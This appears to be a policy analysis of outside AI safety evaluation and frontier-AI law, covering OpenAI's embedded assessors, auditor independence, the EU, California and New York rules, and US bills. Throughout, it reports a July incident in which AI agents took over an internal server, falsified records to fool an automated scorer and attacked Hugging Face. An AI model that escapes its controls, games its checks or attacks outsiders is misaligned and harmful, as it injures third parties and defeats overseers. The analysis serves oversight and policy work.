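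OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on November 16, the same day that California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro reports that METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

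These assessors have much less freedom than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

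Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but documents from Apollo and OpenAI support much of the article's criticism.

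In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, which is close to the cause of the July attack. But the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June passed between staff, and an assessor who can't read staff messages or talk freely with employees would probably have missed them too.

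### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR has tried to avoid depending on developers for money. It says it takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It doesn't seem to need either, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does use free access to developers' models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the OpenAI inquiry alone.

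It depends far more on being invited back. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions, but they probably sometimes chose milder wording over harsher wording.

Some evidence also suggests that METR is willing to offend developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than any other evaluator. A developer can evidently tolerate public criticism, but nobody has yet seen how one would react to a finding that threatened a major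 launch.

Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, sets out minimum conditions for this kind of work and argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do an honest job, but Accenture could lose a valuable partnership if Faculty reported something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

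The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

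AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and the work is much less standardised than measuring smoke. Rechecking their results would also require a second team with the same access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Developers have one good reason to be careful, because every additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal secrets. METR, for example, reported two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

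### What the statutes require

California, New York and the European Union have laws that apply to frontier developers. The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, on similar terms to California |
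| **Training and internal use** | Research before a model goes on sale is largely exempt, but signatories of the code also assess risks during development | Regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risks from internal use | Similar to California |
| **Incident reports** | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
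| **Audit** | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | None | None |
| **Largest penalty** | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois goes further on audits, with SB 315 requiring independent ones from 2028. California passed two more laws in 2026 that affect who does this work. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that check developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a plan for AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence. Laws like these can make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but it takes a requirement like the one in Illinois to make an unwilling developer use one.

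The EU code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what this means. A developer could offer access like OpenAI's six days or like METR's at Anthropic and call either appropriate.

The penalties differ so much that they probably have different effects. In the earlier example, better containment cost the developer $37.5 million more than it saved in expected payments. If containment also removed the risk of a fine, a $1 million fine could hardly change the decision, even if it were certain without containment. But for a company with $70 billion in yearly sales, the largest EU fine would be $2.1 billion, and a chance of just under 2 percent of paying it would be enough to justify the containment.

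This assumes that regulators would impose a penalty near the maximum, which they rarely do for a first offence. But even a tenth of the maximum would matter to the developer if the chance of paying it were about 18 percent.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four measures, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, although Trump calls it "morally binding". Reuters points out that it doesn't explain how the independent reviews should work.

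The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November programme. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord and not Altman's stronger promise of September 12. The accord is so vague that the programme plausibly satisfies it. A weak public commitment can therefore give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it had already promised.

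Congress has not made any of this law. The first large proposal of the year was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill released on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

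On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that it draws on the larger one. Developers' duties would depend on their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

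Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a stricter outline on October 7. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to pass audits before releasing covered models, give auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, and report losses of control over autonomous agents.

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill, under which a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this safeguard is too weak,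 because an auditor who will be paid whatever he finds still wants the company to hire him again.

### What the rules would have required in July

Each reporting deadline depends on the date it is counted from. OpenAI found on July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal server, and on July 20 it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the last day to report under each rule, assuming the event counted as a reportable incident.

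| Rule | If the clock started July 5 | If it started July 20 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York RAISE Act** | July 8 | July 23 | Not in force until January 2027 |
| **EU code, for a serious cyber breach** | July 10 | July 25 | In force, but no fines before August 2 |
| **California SB 53** | July 20 | August 4 | In force |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Under the New York or EU deadline, a report about the internal server could have reached a government before the attack began. California's deadline would have let OpenAI wait until the day it learned the full extent of the incident. If the deadlines were counted from July 20, all three fell after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21, so none would have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner.

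The server takeover probably didn't count under any of these laws. In California, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The agents falsified some records, but OpenAI could argue that they meant to fool an automated scorer and that nothing close to a catastrophe was likely. New York's definitions are similar.

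The EU code fits better because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. But most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the AI Act largely exempts research before sale. OpenAI's duty to report would have depended mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about one in ten of the 1,196 transcripts from the broader search. Helen Toner's view is that no existing policy would have forced OpenAI to tell even a government body about the attack. That therefore looks right for California and debatable for Europe.

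An audit like the one Illinois will require, or one by the outside auditor in the White House accord, might have found that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on most research. An audit could have prevented the attack this way only if it covered research systems as well as products. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could not have suspended anything, because no public evidence puts the expected damage near $1 billion.

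Cantwell's outline fits the facts most closely. It covers agents that escape secure testing environments, and it would require losses of control to be reported, with no stated minimum of deaths or damage. If Congress had combined it with New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by July 8. But the report would have gone to the government, and it would have protected Hugging Face only if officials had acted on it within three days or made OpenAI stop its tests. At that point nobody knew which company the agents would attack.

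### Whether the rules should be mandatory

The best argument for binding rules is that they apply even to the developers that least want them. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms and could presumably withdraw access. A careless competitor can refuse outside evaluation and save the money. In the two-developer game, a penalty reverses the result only if it applies to every developer that continues, and no voluntary programme can impose such a penalty. Binding rules can also protect a careful developer from investors who ask why it spends more on containment than its rivals.

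Opponents reply that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, who could catch up while American companies deal with auditors. This is a serious objection to a long mandatory pause, but a much weaker one to incident reports, which take some staff time but don't delay training. An audit takes more work, but METR's access at Anthropic doesn't seem to have slowed the company's releases. The EU's rules also cover any Chinese developer that sells a sufficiently powerful model there, but not one that stays out of the EU market.

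Rules can also slow down defenders. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. During such a suspension, customers who use the models to find software flaws lose time, while attackers may not. Requiring an audit before release could cause a similar delay each time a better model appeared. Regulators could shorten this delay for vetted defenders by letting them use a model during the audit. Reporting rules would not restrict defenders' access to models.

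The third objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $70 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.01% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend a tenth. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws address this by basing duties on a developer's size, but a small developer might then train a dangerous model with little supervision.

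Large developers can also gain from a law that is too weak. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's, and would forbid any federal agency other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers have done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

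The risk of capture is a good reason to be suspicious of a federal law that replaces state rules with lower standards, but it does not justify having no law, because developers have even more influence over rules they write for themselves. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act does not show that the act is weak, because a company that already admits outside assessors and pays for extra monitoring would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

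Congress could start with the least controversial measure, a short deadline for reporting any escape from a test environment, with a penalty large enough to matter to developers. This would place little burden on them and would have applied to OpenAI before July 11. Outside audits with a central fund would take longer to arrange. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models and finds support in both parties for requiring risk frameworks. But Republicans still hold the White House, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
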